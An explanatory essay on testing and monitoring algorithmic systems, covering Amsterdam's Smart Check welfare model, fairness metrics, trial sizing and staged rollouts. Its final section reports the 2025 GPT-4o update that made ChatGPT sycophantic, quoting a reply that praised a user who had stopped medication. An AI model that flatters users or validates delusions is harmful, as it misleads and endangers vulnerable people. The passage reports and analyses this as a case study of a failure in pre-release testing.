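In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Hospital records eventually show which children needed surgery, but nobody finds out whether a welfare application deserved investigation unless someone looks into it. City experts therefore re-examined the applications that the model had flagged, and their conclusions had no consequences for the applicants.

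The model was about 30% more likely to flag people wrongly if they did not have Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely if their nationality was non-Western rather than Western. It was also 14% more likely to flag men wrongly than women.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which developers rarely do before replacing a human process. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. This gave the city a realistic standard for the model, since the human process it would replace was also biased.

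### Four measures of fairness

There are several ways to measure which group a model wrongly flags more often, and they can give opposite results. Figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the city's original model show this. In the table, TP (true positives) is the number of people the model flagged correctly, FP (false positives) is the number it flagged wrongly, and TN (true negatives) is the number it correctly did not flag.

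| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged (equal under "statistical parity") | (TP + FP) ÷ all | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of flags ("false discovery rate") | FP ÷ (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants ("false positive share") | FP ÷ all | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
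| Wrong flags as a share of those who did not need investigating ("false positive rate") | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The third row is the product of the first two. For Dutch applicants, 34.58% × 39.60% is about 13.7%, and for non-Dutch applicants, 53.04% × 33.33% is about 17.7%. Dividing the second result by the first gives 1.29, which matches the 30% difference the city found.

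Statistical parity matters to someone who thinks officials should scrutinise every group equally, whatever they expect to find. The false discovery rate matters to someone who thinks a flag should be equally good evidence against anyone who gets one. By that standard the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The false positive share measures the burden of wrongful suspicion on a group as a whole. The false positive rate matters to an individual who has done nothing wrong and wants the same chance of being left alone as anyone else.

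The city chose to equalise the false positive share because an unwarranted investigation can do real harm, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the predictions. The choice was defensible, but the city had settled a disagreement about how to specify fairness, of the kind van de Poel describes, before the public had heard of the model.

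The measures conflict because the two groups differed in how many people the city considered worth investigating. Dividing the third row by the fourth gives the share who did not need it: 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, of the Dutch applicants, and 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, of the non-Dutch. In other words,

false positive share = false positive rate × share who did not need investigating.

If the share of innocent applicants differs between two groups, the groups can't have both the same false positive share and the same chance of an innocent applicant being flagged, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Suppose the city had flagged 40% of each group and been wrong about 35% of the flags in each. The first three measures would then be equal, with 14% of each group wrongly flagged. But an innocent Dutch applicant would face a 26% chance of a flag (14 ÷ 53), and an innocent non-Dutch applicant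 a 35% chance (14 ÷ 40). The non-Dutch applicant would have a reasonable complaint even if Amsterdam had met its own definition of fairness perfectly.

Changing a poor model can improve several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it writes that reducing bias under one definition always increases it under another. But once the easy improvements have been made, somebody has to decide which inequality to accept.

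Those 53% and 40% figures also depend on the city's labels. If investigators had looked harder at non-Dutch applicants, or judged the same mistake more severely, part of the difference would come from the old process. No calculation on the same data can show how large that part is.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they could remove the bias against migrants. They used reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others during training without changing the cases themselves.

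An invented example shows the usual method. Take 100 past cases of people with a Western nationality, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 of people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them worth investigating. If nationality made no difference, one would expect 50 in each group. The weight of each case is the expected number divided by the actual one:

| Past cases | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
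|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western nationality | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 |

With these weights, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model no longer does better in training by raising scores for other details that are more common among people with a foreign nationality, such as a large number of addresses. Amsterdam shifted the weights in these directions.

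Reweighting worked by the city's own measure, since the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and the city had not tried to correct the bias against men. Lighthouse Reports later found that full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting increased the difference. A city spokesperson said that the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

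Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of something similar. He wrote to officials that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postal codes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Groups can always be divided further, and each smaller group has fewer cases to check. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a model is fair, and equally about any claim that caseworkers are.

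The city made stronger claims in public. Before the pilot, *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the government's national Algorithm Register, stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could judge better than a staff member which applications were worth investigating. The pilot was meant to test these claims.

After the Toronto researchers retrained their kidney model, they ran a second silent trial on new scans. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor openresearch.amsterdam mentions an equivalent step in Amsterdam before the city used the corrected model on live applications.

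### The live pilot of 2023

During the pilot, Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them. Before any investigation of a flagged application, a staff member worked through a flowchart of six questions, including whether the model's three most important data points clearly suggested something irregular and whether the applicant lived in supported housing. If the staff member agreed with the flag, a specialist investigated and gave advice, and another employee made the final decision. The city trained the staff not to accept the model's label automatically. Applications without a flag went through ordinary processing, where an employee could still refer them to the investigators.

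Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, which the city had wanted to reduce. The training data is the likely cause. More than half of the 3,400 old cases were labeled "worth investigating", whereas the city's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such cases learns that problems are common.

As a rough calculation, suppose that exactly half of the training cases were worth investigating and that the scores were accurate for those cases. A score of 0.56 would then mean odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applications are worth investigating, the starting odds are 0.07 to 0.93, or 0.075 to 1, instead of the 1 to 1 in training. The odds for the same application shrink to 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096 to 1, which is a probability of about 9%. The model would still flag it as "more likely than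 not" worth investigating. For a score at the threshold to mean a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

These numbers illustrate the effect rather than measure it. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, which may not match the share with real problems, and people who had already aroused suspicion may differ from ordinary applicants in other ways. But the direction of the effect is clear, and the pilot's results are consistent with it. Smart Check flagged 408 applications, or 26%. At the caseworkers' rate of 7%, it would have flagged about 110.

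This was a technical fault, and Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the threshold would have easily fixed it. A silent run on current applications could also have revealed it, since counting flags does not require anyone to act on them. Still, it affected the conflict between catching errors and leaving people in peace, because each extra flag exposed another applicant to scrutiny.

The bias was harder to explain. The original model had wrongly flagged non-Dutch people and men too often. In the pilot, the reweighted model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had tended to flag the same two groups by mistake.

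Reweighting may have overcorrected the scores if the link between nationality and problems in the old investigations was weaker among ordinary applicants. This would not obviously explain the change for women, since the weights concerned only nationality. The standard for a justified flag may also have shifted, because staff judged each one. Some of the reversal could also have been chance, since 1,582 applications may be too few to settle whether the model was biased.

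### Where the accounts disagree

The published accounts of the pilot differ on basic facts.

| Account | Dates in 2023 | Role of human screeners | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse Reports | June to August | The model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening | More investigations; about the same chance of finding a problem |
| Pulitzer Center | City planned to start in March | A person reviewed the same applications at the same time | More flags; no better than caseworkers |
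| openresearch.amsterdam | April to August | Not described | Appeared better than the old method; fewer false positives |
| Çapkurt | April to August | Staff checked the applications that the model flagged | More effective than the manual process |
| Algorithm Register | April to July, with an end date of September | Staff checked the applications that the model flagged | Only the claims made before the pilot |

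The discrepancies in dates matter least. The city may have planned to start the pilot in March and started later, and people may differ on whether preparation or evaluation counts as part of it. Sources also disagree about when the project ended. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the city's decision to shelve it to autumn 2024, but the newsroom's own technical account and the city both give November 2023.

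The disagreement over human screening is more serious because the screening method determined what the pilot could measure. If caseworkers had independently screened all 1,582 applications, the city could have compared their decisions with the model's on the same people. If they saw only the applications the model had flagged, the city could compare the pilot only with earlier periods, when the applicants were different. The Algorithm Register and Çapkurt both describe staff checking applications after the model had flagged them. That fits the technical account from Lighthouse Reports better than simultaneous review does, though the city may have reviewed some applications both ways.

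Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Çapkurt, who relies on the city's final evaluation, writes that the model achieved an important aim of the pilot by selecting applications more effectively than the manual process. The journalists found hardly any difference in how often a flag was right. Both could be roughly true if they counted different things. In an invented example, caseworkers flag 110 applications and are wrong about 60, an error rate of 55%, while the model flags 408 and is wrong about 210, a rate of 51%. A city official could report this as an improvement, even though 150 more people would have come under suspicion for no reason. However, openresearch.amsterdam refers to a fall in the number of false positives, which this example would not explain.

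Neither side's evidence is fully independent. The city evaluated its own project, and Lighthouse Reports had to rely on totals that the city calculated. When officials reran parts of the analysis, they couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test cases. Some results also differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the conclusions stayed the same. The journalists published their code and the totals, so others can check their arithmetic. The available evidence from the pilot gives no good reason to think that Smart Check was better than a caseworker, but it doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

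### The decision to stop

By the end of the pilot, de Koning said, the city could not "definitely" claim that the model was not discriminating. He and some of his colleagues wanted about another year to test and refine it. In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to abandon the model because it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed in April 2024 not to extend the pilot or develop the model further.

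His reason was that the city could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody ever can, and that the city should ask how much bias is acceptable and how to minimize it. She is vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project, but her objection is sound. No system could pass a gate that requires certainty, and neither could the caseworkers. For the gate to be useful, the city would have to specify, before seeing the results, the measure of fairness, the groups to compare and the largest difference it would tolerate. Without these criteria, the alderman had to judge what he could defend in public. He told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias.

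### Was the pilot a success?

De Koning had liked the project because the city would "see if it was going to work" instead of insisting that it must. By that standard, the pilot succeeded, because the city tried an idea, found that it fell short and withdrew it after 1,582 applications. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, a small sum compared with the cost of the childcare scandal.

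De Zwart and the Participation Council think the pilot should never have begun. De Zwart says the city used every tool responsible AI experts recommend and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. The pilot's numbers lend some support to the Council's proportionality argument. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 47 of the 1,582 in the pilot would have been. Even if the model had caught all of them, almost nine in ten of its 408 flags would have gone to people who had committed no fraud. The city was also looking for honest mistakes that lead to debt, so not all those flags were pointless, but it could have looked for such mistakes by helping people with the form.

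IJmker asked what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to talk to people in person. She also thought that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. A pilot can't resolve such questions. It could show that this version of Smart Check flagged too many people, but even a successful pilot would not have shown that the city was entitled to score its applicants.

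Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that by stopping, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody in Amsterdam had systematically tried to correct. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the existing process discriminates and adds that the Council had always said so.

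One reason to hold the model to a higher standard than caseworkers is that a caseworker's prejudice affects only the files they handle, while a model applies the same error to everyone. Another is that officials could hide behind the model, as Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association fears. These are reasons for caution about the model, but they don't excuse leaving the caseworkers as they were. The evidence about the caseworkers was probably the project's most useful result, and the city could act on it without an algorithm. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Bodaar, who had helped to plan Smart Check, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

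### The 2026 advice against data-driven profiling

In May 2026 a national advisory body, the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), extended the Participation Council's argument to the whole Dutch government. The government had set up the commission partly because of the childcare scandal. The commission's advice, *Principes voor profilering* (2026), defines data-driven profiling as selecting and categorising citizens by characteristics or behaviour derived from data, which would include Smart Check. The commission argues that profiling is a choice about how the state treats citizens whom it has no concrete reason to suspect, and that officials tend to present it as a merely technical choice.

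The commission wants public bodies to stop their current and planned profiling and instead check people at random or check everyone. If the government still considers profiling necessary, it should first show that the particular use is proportionate and has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects. A central regulator should test each system in advance and look for people whom several agencies keep selecting. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes the proposal as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. In June, member of parliament Beckerman proposed in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026) that the government carry out the recommendations.

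Ghebreab, whose lab Amsterdam had consulted, co-chaired the subcommittee behind the advice. He said in an interview with the University of Amsterdam that research shows random sampling is at least as effective as profiling. That is hard to believe if "effective" means finding errors. Amsterdam's investigators found something wrong in somewhat under half of the applications that caseworkers sent them, and random checks would match this only if a similar share of all applications had something wrong. The claim is more plausible for the broader aims Ghebreab has in mind, such as justice and trust in government. The commission adds that profiling could reduce compliance, because people outside the profile expect not to be checked.

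Random checks also reflect a particular idea of fairness. Suppose that Amsterdam investigated a random 10% of applicants, and that 53% of the Dutch and 40% of the non-Dutch had nothing wrong with their applications, as in the figures above. Every applicant in both groups, innocent or not, would face the same 10% chance of investigation. But the city would wrongly investigate 5.3% of all Dutch applicants and 4.0% of all non-Dutch applicants, so random selection would fail the measure Amsterdam chose for Smart Check, the false positive share. Many people would still consider random selection fair, which suggests that the measure was a poor choice, or at least that it needed more public discussion than it got.

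Checking everyone treats all groups alike, but it also means checking people who don't need it. Until 2007, Amsterdam made a home visit to every welfare applicant. Bodaar said that one motive for building Smart Check was to check only those who really needed it.

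## How many people and how long a trial needs

The size of trial an operator needs depends on what the operator wants to find out, and simple arithmetic gives a good estimate in advance. Amsterdam's trial covered 1,582 welfare applications, which was plenty to show that the model flagged too many people but probably too few to settle whether it treated women worse than men.

### The chance of seeing a rare harm

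Suppose a chatbot seriously harms a fraction *p* of its users. Each user has a chance of 1 − *p* of escaping. If users are independent of one another, the chance that all *n* people in a trial escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has a 10% chance of producing at least one case, and a trial with 10,000 users has a 63% chance. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 users, of whom three on average will suffer the harm if the trial runs to its end. That average is the same for any rare harm, because a 95% chance requires about 3/*p* users, where *p* is the fraction of users the harm affects.

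In practice a trial usually needs to be larger, because someone has to notice the harm and report it. If only one victim in ten does so, the trial needs 300,000 users and harms thirty of them. One report may also look like an accident. A developer who wants at least three cases before concluding that there is a pattern needs about 63,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing them, even if every victim reports the harm.

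Thirty thousand conversations provide less information if they come from 300 people than if they come from 30,000, because one person's conversations resemble each other. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent conversations by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between conversations from the same person. With 100 conversations per person and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 conversations provide about as much information as 2,750 independent ones.

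### The rule of three

A trial that finds no cases at all still puts a limit on how common the harm can be. To find the limit, ask which value of *p* would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If *n* independent cases produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

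Amsterdam also piloted a chatbot for office work in a trial of ordinary size. Amsterdam Intelligence's *Generative AI Pilot* (2024) analyses the prompts of 150 civil servants who used the tool for four weeks. If none of them had experienced a particular harm, the rule's limit would have been 3/150, or 2%. A service for 100,000 residents could still harm 2,000 of them in four weeks. Common faults are much easier to find. In the same pilot, 38% of prompts asked for factual information, and the analysts could verify only 58% of the responses as correct.

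The limit applies separately to each group a developer cares about. If 1% of users have an eating disorder, a random trial with 30,000 users includes about 300 of them. If the trial finds no problems, the limit for that group is 1%, compared with 1 in 10,000 for users overall. Lowering the group's limit to 1 in 10,000 would take three million random users, so it makes more sense to recruit people from the group deliberately, with proper care, or to look for the problem in some other way.

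### Comparing wrongful flags for women and men

In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. An example with assumed numbers, not the pilot's own counts, helps show how much chance could have contributed. In this example, there are 1,600 applications, half from each sex, and the model wrongly flags 110 of the 800 men, or 13.75%. That is close to the 13.70% that Lighthouse Reports gives for Dutch applicants under the city's original model. A 22% higher rate for women means 134 wrongful flags, or 16.75%, a difference of 24 people.

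The standard error of a difference between two shares is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂],

which here is 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap of 3 points, from −0.5 to 6.5 points. In relative terms, the data are compatible with anything from women being 3% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to their being 54% more likely. A model that treated the sexes equally would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in ten.

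The city came to a similar view in its final evaluation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it could not determine from the bias analysis whether the model had a discriminatory effect. This is a weaker finding than that of the journalists, who reported that new biases had emerged.

It would have been just as hard to show that the model was fair. Suppose the trial had wrongly flagged 110 women and 110 men. The 95% interval would have run from women being 22% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 28% more likely, so even this equal result could not have ruled out a gap as large as the one the city saw. If the true gap were 22%, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 39% of the time. A finding of no bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large a bias the trial could have detected.

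Under the same assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting a 22% gap requires about 4,500 applications. Showing that the two rates are within 10% of each other requires about 10,600, even if the observed rates are identical. The pilot processed its 1,582 applications in three to five months, depending on whose dates are right, so 4,500 would have taken roughly nine to fourteen months. The extra year the project manager wanted would probably have been enough to reach 4,500. But he also wanted to refine the model, and every substantial change would have restarted the count.

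A finding of bias may also be a false alarm if the analyst compared many groups. The city gave the journalists results for eight ways of dividing applicants: by gender, by three age limits, by Dutch and by Western citizenship, and by full-time and part-time parenthood. If a model is fair on all eight and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The real figure is lower because the groups overlap, but an analyst who searches enough groups will eventually find a gap. The usual remedy is to treat the gap as a lead and check that one comparison on new cases.

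Amsterdam may still have been right to stop. The 22% gap was the best single estimate available, and an official who puts the burden of proof on the model's supporters doesn't have to wait until it is certain that the model is biased. But a gate that requires only "no statistically significant difference between groups" would be a mistake, because that condition is easier to meet with fewer people in the trial. A better gate would require the whole interval to lie within a limit chosen beforehand. A small city may never have enough applicants to meet that condition, and would then have to justify the system on other grounds or do without it.

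### A stepwise rollout

Companies with millions of users can get large samples without exposing everyone at once. They release a change to a small share of users and widen the release in steps. In 2019 Xia and colleagues at Microsoft described how to run a randomised comparison at each step, so that the same release limits harm and measures the effect of the change. LinkedIn, the professional network, typically goes through 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, according to Han, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*. The procedure works like this:

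1. Before the release, fix the steps, the waiting time at each one, the guardrail measures (signs of harm that must not get worse), and the limit for each measure.
2. Give the new version to a random share of users. At later steps, leave those users on it and draw more from the rest. To go from 10% to 25%, for example, each remaining user gets a chance of 15/90, or one in six.
3. Wait for the full period, unless a measure crosses an emergency limit.
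4. Compare the users who have the new version with those who don't. If a guardrail measure is over its limit, return everyone to the old version. If the data are too few to tell, stay at the same step. Otherwise move to the next one.

For a service with a million users, the formula for rare harms shows what each step can reveal:

| Share on the new version | Users | Chance of at least one case, if the harm strikes 1 in 10,000 | Average number of cases at that rate | Chance of at least one case, if the harm strikes 1 in a million |
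|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 1% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 99% | 5 | 5% |
| 10% | 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 10% |
| 25% | 250,000 | over 99.9% | 25 | 22% |
| 50% | 500,000 | over 99.9% | 50 | 39% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 100 | 63% |

Stopping at 5% instead of releasing to everyone would spare about 95 people the more common harm. The rarer harm will most likely go unnoticed at every step. Small steps also make comparisons between versions less precise. With the same million users, the standard error of a difference is about five times as large when 1% have the new version as when half do, which is why LinkedIn waits for the 50% step to measure a feature's effect.

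Meta applies a version of this procedure to every change in its software. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that installs a change on a few servers or in a small region, waits for a period called the bake time, and compares those servers with unchanged ones. If a check fails, most services automatically go back to the previous version, while some pause and alert an engineer. For many faults, comparing with unchanged servers works better than a fixed limit because daily changes in traffic affect both groups. Engineers can switch off a check at the smallest steps, where there is too little data to judge.

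False alarms were the main ongoing problem. They held up releases, and engineers who saw too many of them stopped investigating. Meta cut the rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, partly by letting engineers test a proposed check on 30 days of past data to see how many real incidents it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Most teams never changed the default checks, so improving the defaults did more good overall than helping individual teams write better checks.

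Those defaults cover processor and memory use, crashes and errors. A chatbot that began to flatter its users might not use more memory or crash more often, so it could pass all of them. To catch a value conflict, a team has to choose a guardrail measure for each value at stake, such as needless refusals alongside unsafe answers.

### Checking the results repeatedly

A test designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm keeps to that figure only if the team checks the data once. If the team checks five times, at equal intervals as the data accumulate, and stops at the first significant result, a harmless change has about a 14% chance of setting off an alarm. With ten checks, the chance is about 19%.

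The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of looks, so a team that looks five times uses 1% each time. Sequential tests make better use of the data. Some use a very strict threshold at the early looks and nearly the usual one at the last, while others stay valid however often the team looks. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on upgrading robots and similar systems, cites a framework by Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) that combines sequential testing with a staged rollout.

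The correction makes the threshold stricter, so a real harm takes longer to detect. If the possible harm is serious and going back to the old version is easy, a team may sensibly accept more false alarms.

Repetition is more dangerous when a team repeats a failed check until it passes. Suppose a check catches a harmful change 80% of the time, and the team tries again with fresh data after each failure. The chance that the change gets through within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The stopping rule should therefore limit retries as well as looks at the data. Meta uses later attempts to release the same change as one clue to whether an alarm was real, presumably because engineers try again when they think it was false. But engineers may also try again because they are impatient.

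### Problems that more users of the same kind cannot fix

A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't fix a trial's other weaknesses. People may use a feature heavily at first because it is new, or dislike it because they were used to the old one. A one-week trial with a million users would measure that early reaction precisely, but the team would learn little about the effect in the sixth month. The team can get some idea of the later effect by following the same users and checking whether the difference from the old version shrinks or grows each week.

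The same problem is more serious for slow harms. A trial in which 30,000 people use a chatbot for one week adds up to nearly 600 years of use, but it can't reveal a dependence that takes three months to develop. KL and colleagues mention faults that appear only after hours of traffic, and say that even then a release can't wait indefinitely, because other changes are queued behind it. For harms that take months, a company could move most users to the new version and keep a random few on the old one for comparison, though those few would miss out if the new version is better.

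The people in a trial may also differ from those who use the system later. Facebook has released software to its own employees first, according to *Continuous Integration, Delivery and Deployment* (2017), a review of research on software releases. Employees are convenient testers and probably good at describing faults, but they know the product unusually well. Amsterdam's 150 civil servants would also poorly represent residents asking a city chatbot about their benefits, even if there were 15,000 of them. A random sample of users represents the people who already use a product, but not those who will join because of the new feature.

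### Effects that appear only at scale

The usual analysis of an A/B test assumes that one user's result doesn't depend on which version other users have. That assumption often fails in markets and social networks, and the effect of a feature then changes as more people get it.

Han and colleagues give an example from LinkedIn, which had improved the member information that advertisers use to choose an audience. When LinkedIn had applied the improvement to only a small share of members, those members saw more advertisements than the others. The difference shrank as LinkedIn extended the improvement to more members, because the advertisers' total budget barely grew.

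Suppose 100 members share 1,000 advertisements, and an improved profile makes a member twice as likely to receive each one. If one member has an improved profile, they get about 20 advertisements and the others get about 10 each. If 50 members have one, they get about 13 each and the rest get about 7. If everybody has one, they all get 10 again. The feature therefore appears to double a member's advertisements when only one person has it, but it has no effect at full scale.

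For advertisements, this is mostly a measurement problem. It would be a value conflict if the feature were an AI tool that improves job applications, because interviews are scarce and each user's advantage would come at the expense of other applicants. A 1% trial would spread that loss so thinly that nobody would notice it.

Han and colleagues developed tests that use the growing share of users to detect such interaction. The simplest one compares two steps, say 10% and 25%:

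1. Take the users who had the new version at both steps, and pair each with a similar user who had the old version at both.
2. Calculate the difference in outcome within each pair at the first step and again at the second.
3. Calculate how much the average difference changed between the steps.
4. For each pair, randomly swap the two steps' results or leave them alone, then recalculate the change. Repeat this many times.
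5. Count how often the shuffled data give a change at least as large as the real one. If they rarely do, chance is a poor explanation and users are probably affecting one another.

The swapping works because, without interaction, a pair's difference should be about the same at both steps. LinkedIn runs the test after the 25% step and uses the results to decide which features most need a more careful experiment, in which two halves of the advertising market have separate budgets. Only one such experiment can run at a time, and teams wait weeks for a turn.

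This simple test assumes that a feature's effect on a user does not carry over from one step to the next and that outside events affect everyone alike. A novelty effect breaks the first assumption. If users lose interest in a feature between the two steps, the difference shrinks and the test may wrongly indicate interaction. Han and colleagues also propose a second test that doesn't need either assumption. They take users whose own version stayed the same and check whether their results changed with the share of, for instance, their friends who had the new one. In simulations on a real network of 1,657 Facebook users, the second test was less likely than the first to detect interaction that existed. The researchers left open how to correct either test for a team that checks after every step and stops at the first sign of trouble.

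Both tests can find only effects that have begun by the latest step and that appear in outcomes the company measures. They would miss pressure from employers to use an app, for example, if it began later. A developer can sometimes get closer to the conditions of full use by giving the new version to everyone in a few towns and comparing them with other towns. But for many purposes ten towns count as only ten cases, however many people live in them, so such a trial measures the effect less precisely.

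### The miles needed to show that a driverless car is safe

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are safe. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 3/1.09 × 100 million miles, about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

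Measuring the death rate takes far longer than putting an upper bound on it. Estimating it to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, from (1.96/0.2)². At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Ten years later, a commercial fleet has come close to the smaller number. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, and the company has put its pace at over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles around July but would still need about forty years to reach 8.8 billion. The 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

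Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a trial can estimate their rate sooner. Waymo calculates that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a difference of 47 crashes. This implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. If the expected figure is exactly 50, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of between about 82% and 99%. This is strong evidence of a large benefit, though the death rate remains uncertain.

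Waymo's driving record is evidence about the roads its cars have driven on. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, whereas the national death rate includes country roads. The miles also come from several years of changing software. If a new version drives differently, the miles driven by older versions are weaker evidence about it, and the company has to judge how many of them still count.

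## Monitoring and what it can fail to see

Some harms are too rare or too slow for a trial to reveal, and operators can find them only by monitoring the system after release. Monitoring leads to a remedy only if four things happen in turn:

1. A person or a program records a signal, such as a rating, a complaint or a conversation.
2. Someone reads it, or software does.
3. The reader recognises it as a problem of values, rather than as a matter of taste or even a success.
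4. Someone with authority over the system acts.

The chain from problem to action can fail at any of its four steps. The system presumably had no record of the Thai nurses talking patients out of the eye-screening study. Meta's engineers stopped investigating alarms after too many proved false. Waymo says city staff in Santa Monica looked into the noise and found no breach of the standards, but the neighbours still had trouble sleeping. Amsterdam's Participation Council recognised a conflict but had no power to stop the model. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of problems would lead to action.

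### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

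The fault came from training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

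OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before releasing it. The table combines the company's account with *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
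| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it slightly "off" |

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its published rules for the model prohibited sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

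The two accounts differ on whether the testers identified the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged it and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the company is right, the chain broke at the third link, because the testers sensed that something was wrong but did not identify it. If the employees are right, the testers identified the problem and managers overruled them, so a better test might have made little difference. OpenAI concedes that it was wrong to choose the users' approval over the testers' doubts.

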